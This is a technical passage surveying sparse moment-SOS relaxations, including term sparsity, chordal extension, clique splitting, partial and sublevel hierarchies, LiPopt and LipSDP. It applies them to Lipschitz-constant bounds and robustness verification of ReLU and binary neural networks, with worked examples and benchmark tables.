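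The full objective of the running example is t₁ + C/2. The linear term t₁ changes sign under the flip, and it also joins 1 to t₁ in the graph. This edge merges the two components into a single block of 11 rows, which removes the whole saving.

### Full blocks or chordal extension

With full components, the bound reaches the dense order-d bound after finitely many passes. Once the graph stops changing, no moment outside the blocks appears inside any block. We can then set the missing moments to zero, and the complete matrix is positive semidefinite because each block is.

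*Chordal-TSSOS* (Wang, Magron and Lasserre, 2020) uses the chordal extension instead. The resulting blocks are smaller but overlap, so filling the gaps with zeros no longer works and the guarantee is lost.

For C alone, the smallest chordal extension joins 1, t₁t₂ and s₁s₂ to one another. This gives four blocks of four rows, each containing these three monomials and one product from C. The cycle splits into two triangles. By symmetry, we can take the pseudo-averages of t₁t₂, s₁s₂ and t₁t₂s₁s₂ to be zero, and those of the four products in C to be c, c, c and −c. Each block of four then requires 3c² ≤ 1, so the bound on C is 4/√3, or about 2.309. The true maximum is 2 and the first-order bound is 2.828. On the second pass, the three new products are on the list and join the rows that were still separate within each block. This restores the blocks of 7 and 4 rows and makes the bound exact.

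Chordal extension still reduces the block size when the term t₁ is included. One such extension has blocks of at most five rows. Its first pass gives a bound of at least 2.11, compared with the exact value of 2. Its second pass is exact because it allows the squares g² and h² from the previous section.

More passes do not always improve the bound. Wang and colleagues give a polynomial in three variables whose minimum is 0. The dense relaxation finds this minimum, but the chordal version returns −0.00355, and its graph stops changing after the first pass. They suggest starting with chordal extension and switching to full components if the bounds do not converge.

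At order one, neither version weakens the bound on a quadratic problem. Each entry of the first-order matrix stands for a different monomial, so entries whose monomials do not occur in the problem are not needed. Since raising the order d never makes the bound worse, the order-two chordal bound for such a problem is at least as tight as the bound from Shor's relaxation, even after one pass.

### Monomials in a neural network

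The standard encoding of a ReLU network has no sign symmetries. The constraint z ≥ 0 contains z as a linear term, and z − v ≥ 0 contains a linear term for every variable that feeds the neuron with a nonzero weight. Flipping the sign of any of these variables changes a monomial in the problem.

With full components, the order-two matrix therefore returns to its full size after only two passes. The first pass joins the constant to every variable, which puts all variables in one component and adds all their products to the list. The second pass joins every product to the constant. Biases do not affect this argument, because each neuron's output already occurs as a term by itself.

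The first pass can still reduce the matrix size somewhat. Suppose a network has 10 inputs and one hidden layer of 10 neurons, and the objective is linear. The dense order-two moment matrix has 231 rows. The table gives the number of rows in its largest block.

| Nonzero weights | Full components, pass 1 | Full components, pass 2 | Chordal extension, pass 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 141 | 231 | 21 |
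| 10 of 100 | 51 | 231 | 21 |

The block of 141 rows contains the constant, the 20 variables, their squares and one product for each nonzero weight. Products of two inputs or of two neurons do not occur in the problem, and each forms its own block with a single row. With chordal extension, the largest block contains only the constant and the 20 squares and is no larger than the first-order matrix.

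Only weights that are exactly zero remove monomials, so merely shrinking a weight without pruning it does not help. Convolutional layers have the same advantage as pruned ones. A neuron connected to a 9-pixel patch of a 784-pixel image contributes 9 products instead of 784. Azuma and colleagues also use zero weights to form blocks, but they group neurons that share inputs instead of grouping monomials.

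The saving can be larger for Lipschitz constants, because every path of nonzero weights contributes one monomial to the objective. A dense network with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons has 7.84 million such monomials. If pruning keeps a random tenth of the weights in each hidden layer, about 78,400 remain.

Products of neurons and inputs arise even when v is kept as a separate variable. The equation z(z − v) = 0 then contains only z² and zv, and the weights appear only in the affine equation v = w·x + b. But the relaxation also multiplies the affine equation by z, which adds the products of z and the inputs to the list for the next pass.

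Binary networks come closer to having a symmetry. Without a bias, the constraint that encodes a sign neuron contains only products of that neuron with variables in the previous layer, so flipping the sign of every variable leaves the constraint unchanged. A single bias breaks this symmetry, and the batch normalisation in Yang and colleagues' networks generally gives every neuron a bias. A box centred away from the origin also breaks the symmetry, and so does the margin, because it is linear in the last layer.

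Integer weights can also cancel exactly. In the running example, the objective has no linear term in t₂ because its coefficient is 1 − 1 = 0. Such cancellations almost never happen with trained real-valued weights.

### Combining monomials with cliques

Wang, Magron and colleagues (2020), in *CS-TSSOS*, first split the variables into cliques and then split the monomials within each clique. Treating the cliques separately in the second step can destroy convergence, because their matrices share moments. Their example is

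f = 1 + x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃,

with the cliques {x₁, x₂} and {x₂, x₃}. In the second clique, the terms x₃ and x₂x₃ connect 1, x₃ and x₂, so completing the component joins 1 to x₂. The moment of x₂ is now in use, but the first clique's graph has no edge between 1 and x₂. The method therefore keeps one list for all cliques, and the missing edge appears on the second pass.

With full components, the combined bound reaches the clique-based bound of the same order after finitely many passes. As d increases, it converges to the true optimum under Lasserre's conditions for cliques. With chordal extension, the combined bound is not guaranteed to reach the clique-based bound of the same order.

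According to *Global optimization of low-rank polynomials*, grouping by monomials often gives smaller blocks when there are few terms, while cliques are preferable when interactions are local but dense within each group. Two adjacent fully connected layers fit the second case. *TSSOS* (Magron and Wang, 2021) describes a Julia library that supports both methods and their combination.

Wang and colleagues benchmarked cliques with and without the second split, on problems other than neural networks. In one, they minimised a standard quartic test function of 180 variables, with a ball constraint on each group of 20. At order two, cliques alone needed matrices with 231 rows and took 730 seconds on a laptop. Adding one pass of chordal term sparsity reduced the largest block to 21 rows and the time to 1.09 seconds, while the lower bound fell only from 176.64 to 176.62.

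The gain was smaller for maximum cuts, which are closer to the running example because their variables are signs. On a graph with 1,005 nodes, Shor's relaxation gave an upper bound of 1,032. Cliques at order two lowered the bound to 885 in 134 seconds, and one pass with full components gave 893 in 41 seconds. The largest block fell from 120 rows to 92. Those 92 rows are the constant and the 91 products of two variables in a clique of 14. They come from the same split into even and odd monomials that gave a block of 7 rows for C.

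A search found no measurements that isolate the effect of term sparsity on neural networks. Newton and Papachristodoulou used term sparsity together with cliques in the experiments described in the previous section, so their timings do not show how much each contributed. The block counts above suggest that the effect on fully connected layers depends on stopping after the first pass, and only experiments can show how much that loosens the bounds.

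### Sparse sum-of-squares layers

Term sparsity and cliques depend only on which monomials occur, so problems that differ only in their coefficients can share one set of blocks. *Sparse Sum-of-Squares Layers for Certified Learning* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) uses this to train a neural network that predicts the coefficients of a polynomial problem. A final layer solves the sparse semidefinite program and returns its bound, and training adjusts the network to improve that bound. The certificate covers the polynomial problem but does not verify the network.

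The layer's template fixes the monomials, relaxation order, constraints, cliques and blocks. Only the coefficients of the objective can change. The derivative of the optimal value with respect to a monomial's coefficient is therefore that monomial's optimal pseudo-average. The solver has already computed this, so the backward pass never builds a dense matrix.

In the running example, if the objective is αt₁ + C/2, the order-two bound is 1 + |α|. At α = 1 its derivative is 1, which equals L(t₁), as the rule gives. At α = 0 the bound has a kink and so has no derivative. L(t₁) can then take any value from −1 to 1, and the layer uses whichever value the solver returns. The template must also include t₁ from the start, because the blocks of 7 and 4 rows that suffice for C contain no entry for L(t₁) and so cannot bound the objective when α is nonzero.

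Gursoy and Mansard's main speed tests used first-order relaxations of quadratic problems with binary variables on ladder-shaped graphs. When both methods used the same sparse formulation, a complete call with their derivative rule was 1.62 times faster than one with a general-purpose method at 16 variables and 2.65 times faster at 128. Splitting the matrix saved time only on larger problems. The dense formulation was faster up to 64 variables, but the sparse one was 4.38 times faster at 256.

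At 384 variables, the layer used 1.69 GiB of memory, compared with 164 GiB for a dense implementation. Most of this difference comes from the dense implementation's software, which built an index array of about 164 GiB before solving anything, so the figure does not show how much memory dense solvers need in general.

Gursoy and Mansard trained a network to produce designs whose certified lower bound had to improve by at least 0.005. They used problems of sizes 24 and 48 for training and sizes up to 160 for testing, with five random seeds. When the network was trained with the layer, all of its designs met the requirement. At size 160, 12 of 30 designs failed when training used sampled points instead of certificates, and 6 of 30 failed when training estimated the derivatives by re-solving perturbed problems, which also took seven times as many solves. The layer helped only a little on pendulum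 controllers, where training on sampled points also produced certified controllers with only slightly smaller margins.

None of these experiments verifies a ReLU network. The template cannot directly express that problem because the network's weights appear in the constraints, which the layer keeps fixed. A Lipschitz bound like the one in Latorre and colleagues' work would fit, because it requires only 0 ≤ u ≤ 1 for the derivatives and the weights appear only in the objective. Such a layer could in principle be used to train a network towards a smaller certified Lipschitz constant, but Gursoy and Mansard did not test this.

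## Partial second-order relaxations for Lipschitz constants

A single Lipschitz bound for the margin can certify many inputs, so it can justify hours of computation. But for an image classifier, the second-order relaxation of the Lipschitz problem is far too large to solve, even after splitting it by cliques.

### One dense layer

For a network with one hidden layer, uⱼ is again the derivative of neuron j, and t is the vector of numbers between −1 and 1 that replaces the absolute values in the objective. The constraint (uⱼ − ½)(wⱼ·x + bⱼ) ≥ 0 is the obstacle because it puts every input with a nonzero weight into one clique.

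In 2020, Chen and colleagues traced the difficulty to the affine equations vⱼ = wⱼ·x + bⱼ. If we keep vⱼ as a separate variable, only these equations are dense. The derivative constraints become uⱼ(uⱼ − 1) = 0 and (uⱼ − ½)vⱼ ≥ 0, which contain at most two variables each, and the constraints on x and t contain one variable each. They call a problem nearly sparse if a few constraints break a sparsity pattern that all the others follow.

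Their partial relaxation treats sparse and dense constraints differently. It imposes second-order conditions on small groups of variables that together cover all the sparse constraints. One first-order moment matrix contains all the variables and links the groups. Each dense equation h = 0 contributes only the conditions L(h) = 0 and L(h²) = 0.

The large first-order matrix is needed because h² contains products of different pixels, and no small group contains two different pixels. The matrix also contains the products tᵢuⱼ that appear in the objective.

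### The program for one hidden layer

The book *Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (2022) gives the complete program. The groups are {xᵢ, tᵢ} for each input and {uⱼ, vⱼ} for each neuron. Let hⱼ = vⱼ − wⱼ·x − bⱼ, let wⱼᵢ be the weight of input i in neuron j, and let cⱼ be the weight of neuron j in the class score. The program is to

maximise Σᵢⱼ cⱼwⱼᵢ L(tᵢuⱼ)

subject to these conditions:

- L(1) = 1, and the first-order moment matrix of all variables is positive semidefinite.
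- For each neuron, L(hⱼ) = 0 and L(hⱼ²) = 0.
- For each input, the order-two moment matrix of xᵢ and tᵢ is positive semidefinite. So are the localizing matrices of ε² − (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ)² and 1 − tᵢ², each with rows 1, xᵢ and tᵢ.
- For each neuron, the order-two moment matrix of uⱼ and vⱼ is positive semidefinite, and so is the localizing matrix of (uⱼ − ½)vⱼ, with rows 1, uⱼ and vⱼ. In addition, L(uⱼ(uⱼ − 1)q) = 0 for every monomial q of degree at most two in uⱼ and vⱼ.

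For 784 inputs and 500 neurons, the large matrix has 2,569 rows, and each of the 1,284 groups has a moment matrix with 6 rows. A complete order-two matrix in the same variables would have 3.3 million rows.

The condition L(hⱼ) = 0 is redundant because it follows from L(hⱼ²) = 0, since L(hⱼ)² is at most L(hⱼ²). The condition L(hⱼ²) = 0 also gives the large matrix a zero eigenvalue, so the program is never strictly feasible. Substituting wⱼ·x + bⱼ for vⱼ in that matrix would remove this problem and reduce the matrix to 2,069 rows.

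With two hidden layers, the objective contains cubic terms tᵢuⱼuₖ, where uⱼ and uₖ belong to different layers. For each such term, Chen and colleagues add a 3 × 3 moment matrix with rows 1, tᵢ and uⱼuₖ. A network with 40 inputs and layers of 40 and 10 neurons needs 16,000 of these matrices. One larger matrix per neuron in the second layer can also cover the same terms. The published program leaves the entry L(uⱼ²uₖ²) free, which would make the bound infinite. Setting it equal to L(uⱼuₖ) fixes this and is valid because the derivatives uⱼ and uₖ are each 0 or 1.

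### What the small groups add

The partial bound is always valid, because the moments of any distribution over real inputs satisfy all the conditions. It is also never worse than the first-order bound. The condition L(hⱼ²) = 0 makes vⱼ agree with wⱼ·x + bⱼ in every entry of the large matrix, so the program contains the whole first-order relaxation.

A single neuron is enough to see an improvement. The function f(x) = ReLU(x − 2) is zero for −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, so its Lipschitz constant there is 0. At any real input, uv ≥ 0 and (1 − u)v ≤ 0. The first-order relaxation only requires L((u − ½)v) ≥ 0, and

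(u − ½)v = ½[uv − (1 − u)v],

so L(uv) may be negative if L((1 − u)v) is at least as negative. At order two we can multiply the constraint by u² and by (1 − u)², which gives L(uv) ≥ 0 and L((1 − u)v) ≤ 0 separately.

Since v = x − 2, the first of these conditions means that 2L(u) ≤ L(ux). The large matrix implies L(ux)² ≤ L(u²)L(x²) ≤ L(u), so L(u) is at most ¼. The large matrix also implies L(tu)² ≤ L(t²)L(u²) ≤ ¼. The bound is therefore 0.5, compared with √3/2 ≈ 0.866 at first order.

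Raising the order of the group matrices does not lower this bound further, because the moments in the optimal solution are already those of actual distributions of (x, t) and (u, v). The program has no interval bounds on v, and adding v ≤ −1 to the group makes the relaxation exact.

### Why convergence fails

The running example shows that the partial bounds need not converge to the true value. Its first-order solution from the section on the hierarchy represents the signs by vectors with

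s₁ = (t₁ + t₂)/√2 and s₂ = (t₁ − t₂)/√2.

We add the vectors x₁ = t₁/√2, x₂ = t₂/√2, v₁ = s₁ and v₂ = s₂. They satisfy the affine equations v₁ = x₁ + x₂ and v₂ = x₁ − x₂, so the large matrix meets all its conditions.

Each group's moments also come from a probability distribution. In the input groups, t₁ is always 1, t₂ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and xᵢ = tᵢ/√2. In the neuron groups, vⱼ is 1 or −1 with average 1/√2, and uⱼ is 1 when vⱼ is 1 and 0 when vⱼ is −1. The group conditions therefore hold at every order, and the bound stays at 1 + √2 ≈ 2.414, although the true constant is 2.

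Chen and colleagues sketch a limit argument for increasing orders. It assumes that the limiting moments come from one distribution of all the variables. In this example, each group has its own distribution, but no joint distribution matches the large matrix's entries for the products tᵢuⱼ.

### Levels between two orders

*A Sublevel Moment-SOS Hierarchy for Polynomial Optimization* (Chen, Lasserre and colleagues, 2021) generalises this approach. The sublevel hierarchy starts from the order-d relaxation and adds order-(d + 1) moment and localizing matrices for selected subsets of variables. The level is the size of the subsets, and the depth is the number of subsets for each constraint. Level 0 is the order-d relaxation, and a subset that contains all the variables gives the order-(d + 1) relaxation. The partial relaxation is the case with d = 1, level 2 for the sparse constraints and level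 0 for the dense ones.

The subsets can be small enough to fit any memory limit. For example, an order-two moment matrix at level 8 has 45 rows. The difficulty is choosing the subsets. Chen and colleagues compared eight selection rules on two maximum-cut problems with four settings each, and random selection gave the best bound most often.

They then bounded Lipschitz constants for random networks with one hidden layer and equal numbers of inputs and neurons. The table shows some of these 2021 results, with one subset per constraint.

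| Neurons | Box half-width | Best lower bound | Level 0 | Level 4 | Level 8 | Time, level 0 | Time, level 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.1 s | 26 s |
| 20 | 10 | 2.68 | 2.88 | 2.83 | 2.75 | 1.2 s | 61 s |
| 40 | 10 | 7.40 | 9.07 | 8.97 | 8.78 | 33 s | 334 s |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.581 | 0.610 | 0.608 | 0.605 | 0.2 s | 39 s |
| 20 | 0.1 | 1.73 | 2.23 | 2.22 | 2.19 | 4 s | 83 s |
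| 40 | 0.1 | 5.02 | 7.30 | 7.21 | 7.07 | 144 s | 254 s |

For 10 neurons on the large box, level 8 closed the whole gap between the first-order bound and the lower bound. For 40 neurons, it closed 17% of the gap on the large box and 10% on the small one. One likely reason is that these experiments did not use separate variables vⱼ. Without them, the derivative constraint contains every input, and multiplying it by a square produces many moments that no moment matrix restricts.

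Chen and colleagues got similar results when they bounded the output itself for the same networks. With 50 neurons and the large box, level 8 lowered the upper bound from 73.59 to 69.92, while the best lower bound was 27.34. On the small box, only one of the ten networks had a negative maximum, and the first-order bound had already proved that.

The method did better on sparse problems whose variables are 1 or −1. For the maximum-cut graph with 1,005 nodes from the previous section, level 8 gave a bound of 928, compared with 1,032 for Shor's relaxation and 885 for complete order-two cliques. Chen and colleagues conclude that adapting the method to large real networks remains a big challenge.

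### LiPopt

LiPopt, the method of Latorre and colleagues, instead uses linear programs to search for the Krivine certificates described in the section on the hierarchy. It scales the entries of t and the derivatives to the interval from 0 to 1, so each factor in the certificate's products is either a variable or 1 minus a variable. The Lipschitz objective p has degree one more than the number of hidden layers, and the degree of the products must be at least that high.

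These linear programs can be very large. For 784 inputs and one layer of 100 neurons, Latorre and colleagues count about 1.5 million products at degree two and 930 million at degree three. They reduce the number by allowing only products whose variables all lie in the same clique. Each neuron in the last hidden layer defines a clique, which contains that neuron and all the inputs and earlier neurons connected to it by a path of nonzero weights.

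In a fully connected network, each clique contains all the earlier layers, so the saving is limited. Convolutional networks have much smaller cliques, whose size grows only with the cube of the depth if the number of channels is constant. Pruned networks benefit too, but their cliques may lack the running intersection property, so the bounds may not converge to the maximum of p.

LiPopt's looser encoding of the ReLU derivative, 0 ≤ u ≤ 1, lets the solver activate neurons that no single input could activate together. Allowing values between 0 and 1 does not by itself loosen the bound, because the objective is linear in each derivative separately, so some maximiser has only zeros and ones.

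For a local bound, LiPopt uses interval arithmetic to narrow the range of each derivative. For a ReLU, this fixes u for every determined neuron but leaves the full range for undecided ones.

On small problems, either method can be the tighter one:

| Function | True constant | First order | Partial second order | LiPopt, degree two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 2 | 2.414 | 2.414 | 2 |
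| ReLU(x − 2) for −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, without interval bounds | 0 | 0.866 | 0.5 | 1 |

LiPopt is exact on the running example because the short Krivine certificate from the section on the hierarchy has degree two. In the second example, LiPopt does not use the fact that the neuron is always inactive, but interval bounds would reduce its result to 0 as well.

### Random networks in 2020

All measurements below use the sup norm. Chen and colleagues compared their method with LiPopt on random ReLU networks with 80 inputs and one layer of 80 neurons. A parameter s sets the width of the band of nonzero weights, so a larger s means a denser network. They call their bounds global, but they computed them on a box of half-width 10 around the origin. The lower bound is the largest gradient norm found among 50,000 random points. The table gives results for one network per column.

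| Method | s = 20 | s = 40 | s = 60 | s = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial second order | 1.45 (3 s) | 2.05 (8 s) | 2.41 (9 s) | 2.68 (10 s) |
| LiPopt, degree 3 | 1.55 (2 s) | 2.86 (10 s) | 3.85 (21 s) | 4.68 (71 s) |
| LiPopt, degree 4 | 1.43 (128 s) | out of memory | out of memory | out of memory |
| Sampled lower bound | 1.05 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.86 |

The partial relaxation is clearly better on the denser networks, but the order-two conditions contribute little to this result. Averaged over ten networks per setting, the first-order bound was nearly the same as the partial bound on the large box and took less time to compute. On a box of half-width 0.1, the partial bound was strictly tighter for s above 40 but took about five times as long.

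For networks with two hidden layers of 40 and 10 neurons, Chen and colleagues used a version with only first-order conditions and the small matrices for cubic terms. At s = 80, it gave a bound of 2.05 in 174 seconds, while degree-three LiPopt gave 3.57 in 6 seconds. The sampled lower bound was 0.62, so the 2.05 bound may be more than three times the true constant. At s = 40, degree-four LiPopt gave a bound of 0.85, tighter than their 1.16, but took almost eight hours.

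### Trained networks

Latorre and colleagues tested LiPopt on an MNIST network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons. They removed 95% of its weights without losing test accuracy, then bounded the Lipschitz constant of one class score. LiPopt gave upper bounds of 94.6 at degree three and 88.3 at degree four, compared with 98.8 for their first-order semidefinite relaxation and 691.5 for the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. Sampling gave a lower bound of 84.2, so the degree-four bound is at most 5% too high.

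Chen and colleagues used a fully connected MNIST network with 784 inputs and 500 hidden neurons, and also bounded one class score.

| | Partial second order | First order | LiPopt, degree 3 | Sampled lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box half-width 10 | 14.56 | 17.85 | out of memory | 9.69 |
| Time | 12,246 s | 2,869 s | – | – |
| Box half-width 0.1 | 12.70 | 16.07 | out of memory | 8.20 |
| Time | 20,596 s | 4,217 s | – | – |

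On both boxes, the partial relaxation closed at least 40% of the gap between the first-order bound and the true constant. The exact percentage is unknown because the true constant may be higher than the sampled value. The partial relaxation took four to five times as long to compute as the first-order bound.

Even with its cliques, LiPopt would need nearly two billion products at degree three for this network, which explains the memory failure. Degree two would need at most about 3.3 million products, but Chen and colleagues report results only for degrees three and four.

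### Share of inputs certified

To certify images, Chen and colleagues bounded the Lipschitz constant of the score difference for each of the 45 pairs of digits. They used a box of half-width 2 around the origin, which contains every image and all the perturbations they considered. The bounds ranged from 7.36 to 10.23. An image is robust if, for every wrong digit, the correct digit's score is higher by more than ε times the bound for that pair.

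They also trained a network with 80 inputs and 80 hidden neurons to separate points near a sphere of radius 1 from points near a sphere of radius 2. They compared the methods on this network using a million random points. The table shows the percentage certified.

| ε | MNIST, partial second order | Small network, partial second order | Small network, LiPopt degree 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 98.80 | 87.51 | 69.03 |
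| 0.02 | 97.24 | 75.02 | 37.84 |
| 0.03 | 95.16 | 62.46 | 4.78 |
| 0.05 | 90.18 | 37.22 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 67.63 | 0.12 | 0 |

The percentages for the small network are useful for comparing the two bounds but give little evidence of robustness on its data. The random points are spread over a box of half-width 2.9 in 80 dimensions, so a typical point is at a distance of about 15 from the origin, far outside both spheres. LiPopt certifies about as many points at ε = 0.02 as the partial relaxation does at 0.05, which suggests that LiPopt's bound is about 2.5 times as large.

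For MNIST at ε = 0.1, an earlier first-order method had certified 65% of the images, so the gain is less than three percentage points. The network is also a favourable case, because Raghunathan and colleagues had trained it with a first-order bound as part of the objective. If each of the 45 bounds took as long as the 12,246-second bound above, the whole computation would take about six days, or 55 seconds per image for 10,000 test images. Each further image takes almost no additional time.

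### Lipschitz bounds in 2025 and 2026

A search found no newer bounds for these networks and no later second-order Lipschitz measurements. Much of the recent progress concerns the Euclidean norm, where work usually starts from LipSDP, a 2019 semidefinite method.

LipSDP compares two inputs. Let δ be the difference between the two values of a neuron's input and η the difference between the two outputs. A ReLU has slopes between 0 and 1, so η(δ − η) ≥ 0. LipSDP searches for the smallest L for which

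L²|Δx|² − |Δf|² − Σ λη(δ − η)

is a sum of squares, where the sum runs over all neurons and every multiplier λ is non-negative. This is a certificate of degree two, as in the first-order relaxation, but its variables are differences between inputs. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) uses one multiplier per neuron in this way, because counterexamples exist for an earlier version that coupled the neurons.

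Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, improved this method by using the input region to narrow the range of slopes for each neuron, which gives local bounds. They also replaced the large semidefinite program with a sequence of small problems, so computing time grows only linearly with depth. A faster variant solves each problem with a formula. Xu and Sivaranjani report speedups of several orders of magnitude over traditional semidefinite methods. For very small regions, their bounds approach the norm of the derivative at the centre, which is a lower bound on the true constant.

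These results are not directly comparable with those of Chen and colleagues. With 784 pixels, converting a Euclidean bound to the sup norm multiplies it by √784 = 28. A Euclidean bound for the same network would have to be at most 0.52 to match the partial bound of 14.56. Latorre and colleagues found that LipSDP bounds converted this way were too loose to be competitive.

Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants remains the simplest method, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives the Euclidean version as a general upper bound. The tightness of the bound depends on the norm. In the running example, the product is exact for the Euclidean norm, where it equals √2 × √2 = 2, but is twice the true value for the sup norm.

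*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes the same trade-off between computation and accuracy that appeared in 2020. Layer products are quick to compute but can be loose, and sampling methods are often accurate but provide no guarantees. Mixed-integer programming, which searches over the branches of the ReLUs, is exact for ReLU networks on bounded regions but requires much more computation.

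For a new network, the designer can avoid much of this difficulty. *Incremental stability in p=1 and p=∞* (2026) uses activation functions whose derivative matrix has norm exactly 1 almost everywhere, so the activations do not loosen a bound computed from the weights. This approach covers the sup norm, but it cannot verify an existing ReLU network because it requires control over the architecture.

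## Tightening the first order with redundant constraints

The partial relaxations for Lipschitz constants add small order-two matrices to a first-order program. Adding single redundant inequalities instead takes less computation. A redundant constraint follows from the constraints a problem already has, so it excludes no feasible point of the original problem. It can still exclude solutions of the first-order relaxation, because that relaxation imposes each constraint only on average and never multiplies two constraints together.

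### A product of two bounds

Consider a neuron in a binary network. It receives signs y₁, …, yₙ from the previous layer and outputs a = sign(v), where v = w·y + b. Let N be the number of nonzero weights, each of which is 1 or −1. Two linear bounds always hold:

1 + a ≥ 0 and N − w·y ≥ 0.

Their product is therefore non-negative as well:

(1 + a)(N − w·y) ≥ 0.

The two separate bounds restrict only the averages L(a) and L(yₖ). Their product also restricts the averages L(ayₖ), which are other entries of the first-order matrix. It adds one linear inequality and leaves the matrix the same size.

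Order two generates this inequality by itself. Since a and yₖ have square 1, we can write 1 + a as ½(1 + a)² and 1 − wₖyₖ as ½(1 − wₖyₖ)². Adding up over the nonzero weights gives

(1 + a)(N − w·y) = ¼ Σ (1 + a)²(1 − wₖyₖ)².

Each term is the square of a degree-two polynomial, so it can be part of σ₀ in an order-two certificate, but its degree is too high for order one. Adding the product as a constraint makes this one sum of squares available at order one without requiring the full order-two relaxation.

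The argument needs at least one factor that equals a square, and continuous variables do not provide one. On the square 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, 0 ≤ y ≤ 1, the product xy is non-negative, but no Putinar certificate of any order proves this from the four linear bounds. Near the origin, such a certificate would agree with a sum of squares up to terms of degree three, whereas xy takes both signs there. In this case, adding the constraint xy ≥ 0 enforces an inequality that the hierarchy otherwise approaches but does not reach at any finite order.

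### When linear programming gives the better bound

Yang and colleagues used such products to verify binary networks, in a study that they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They start from the encoding a² = 1 and av ≥ 0 and compare its first-order relaxation with a linear program. For |b| < N, the linear program uses −1 ≤ a ≤ 1 and

a ≥ 2v/(N + b) − 1 and a ≤ 2v/(N − b) + 1.

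These two lines and the limits on a enclose the smallest convex set that contains both pieces of the sign function's graph. If we also require a to be 1 or −1, the constraints are exact and the problem becomes a mixed-integer linear program.

Yang and colleagues' first theorem states that every binary network with at least two hidden layers has some linear objective for which the linear program gives a strictly better bound than the first-order relaxation. A neuron with w = (1, 1) and b = ½ shows why. The lower line is a ≥ 0.8(y₁ + y₂) − 0.6, so we minimise

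f = a − 0.8(y₁ + y₂) + 0.6.

The linear program gives the exact minimum, 0. For the first-order relaxation, let y₁ and y₂ always be 1, and let a be 1 or −1 with equal probability. Then v is always 2.5. The constraint av ≥ 0 fails whenever a = −1, but av is 0 on average, so the relaxation allows this solution. The average of f is −1, so the first-order bound is at most −1.

The proof uses the same solution for a general neuron by fixing its inputs at y = w. It considers only that neuron and the layer before it, without showing that earlier layers allow these inputs, and they may not. For example, if one input neuron computes sign(u₁ + u₂ − ½) and another computes sign(u₁ + u₂ + ½), even the relaxation does not allow the first to be 1 while the second is −1. The theorem's claim about every network would need a further argument.

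Yang and colleagues also prove that the second-order relaxation is always at least as tight as the linear program. But their MNIST networks have 1,784 variables, so the order-two moment matrix would have 1.6 million rows.

### Four constraints per neuron

Yang and colleagues therefore keep the first order and replace av ≥ 0 by

- (a + 1)v ≥ 0
- (a − 1)v ≥ 0
- (1 + a)(N − w·y) ≥ 0
- (1 − a)(N + w·y) ≥ 0.

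Half the sum of the first two constraints is av ≥ 0, so the new relaxation is at least as tight as the old one. The second-order relaxation also generates both constraints. For example, (a + 1)v equals ½(1 + a)² times av when a² = 1. For the first hidden layer, whose inputs are continuous, rescaling the input box to [−1, 1] gives constraints of the same form.

Their second theorem states that the tightened bound is never worse than the linear-programming bound, for any network and any linear objective. The proof rests on the identity

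(N + b)(a + 1) − 2v = (a − 1)v + (1 + a)(N − w·y).

The left side is non-negative exactly when a lies on or above the lower line of the linear program. The right side is the sum of two of the new constraints. The other two give the upper line in the same way, so the tightened relaxation implies every constraint of the linear program.

Both pairs of constraints are necessary. In the example with two weights, the constraint (a − 1)v ≥ 0 excludes the solution with value −1, because the average of (a − 1)v there is −2.5. But adding only the two constraints that contain v still leaves a solution with value about −0.31. Adding all four gives the exact value, 0.

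Each of the last two constraints is a sum of N products, one per weight. Imposing every product separately could tighten the bound, but with two layers of 500 neurons, each constraint would then require up to 250,000 inequalities instead of 500.

### Groups of variables

At order one, each constraint's multiplier is a number, so we need to join two variables only if they occur in the same monomial. The four constraints contain products of a neuron and one of its inputs, but no products of two inputs. For a network with two hidden layers, each group therefore consists of the whole first hidden layer and either one network input or one neuron of the second hidden layer.

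A fully connected network with 784 pixels and two layers of 500 neurons has 1,284 groups of 501 variables. Adding pixels increases the number of groups but not their size, so images do not create the large first clique that they do at order two. This split does not weaken the first-order bound (see the section on groups of variables). With three or more hidden layers, some groups contain every neuron from two adjacent hidden layers.

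Yang and colleagues also mention a faster version, in which each group is a pair of neurons from adjacent layers, and note that its bounds are much looser. They state that these pairs have the running intersection property, but two layers of two neurons each already form a four-edge cycle, which lacks it. This explains the looser bounds.

### Tests on binary MNIST networks

The main experiments used two networks, each with two hidden layers of 500 neurons. About 34% of the first network's weights are zero, compared with 19% for the second. Yang and colleagues tried to certify the first 100 test images and compared their relaxation with the linear program and with Gurobi, a mixed-integer solver, which they stopped after 600 seconds per image. Gurobi only had to decide whether any input in the box changes the predicted class, which is easier than computing the smallest margin.

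| Network | Perturbation | Certified, linear program | Certified, tightened relaxation | Certified, solver | Shown not robust, solver | Mean time, relaxation | Mean time, solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 83 | 91 | 95 | 3 | 3.6 s | 0.04 s |
| 1 | 0.50 | 31 | 60 | 94 | 4 | 6.7 s | 1.2 s |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 21 | 50 | 15 | 10.8 s | 252 s |
| 1 | 1.50 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 20 | 38 s | 428 s |
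| 2 | 0.25 | 14 | 59 | 95 | 3 | 12 s | 2.2 s |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 23 | 63 | 9 | 42 s | 221 s |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0 | 9 | 19 | 10 | 139 s | 456 s |

With the added constraints, the relaxation certified about 16 more images than linear programming on the first network and 26 more on the second, averaged over the box sizes. On the first network, it closed between 21% and 53% of the gap between the linear bound and the smallest margin among 10,000 random inputs, depending on the box size. Linear programming took less than 0.1 seconds per image.

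The solver nevertheless certified more images in every row. For the first network at 0.50, it was faster than the relaxation and certified 34 images that the relaxation left undecided. At larger perturbations the solver often timed out. The relaxation's running time grew more slowly than the solver's, but it still increased about tenfold over the range tested on each network.

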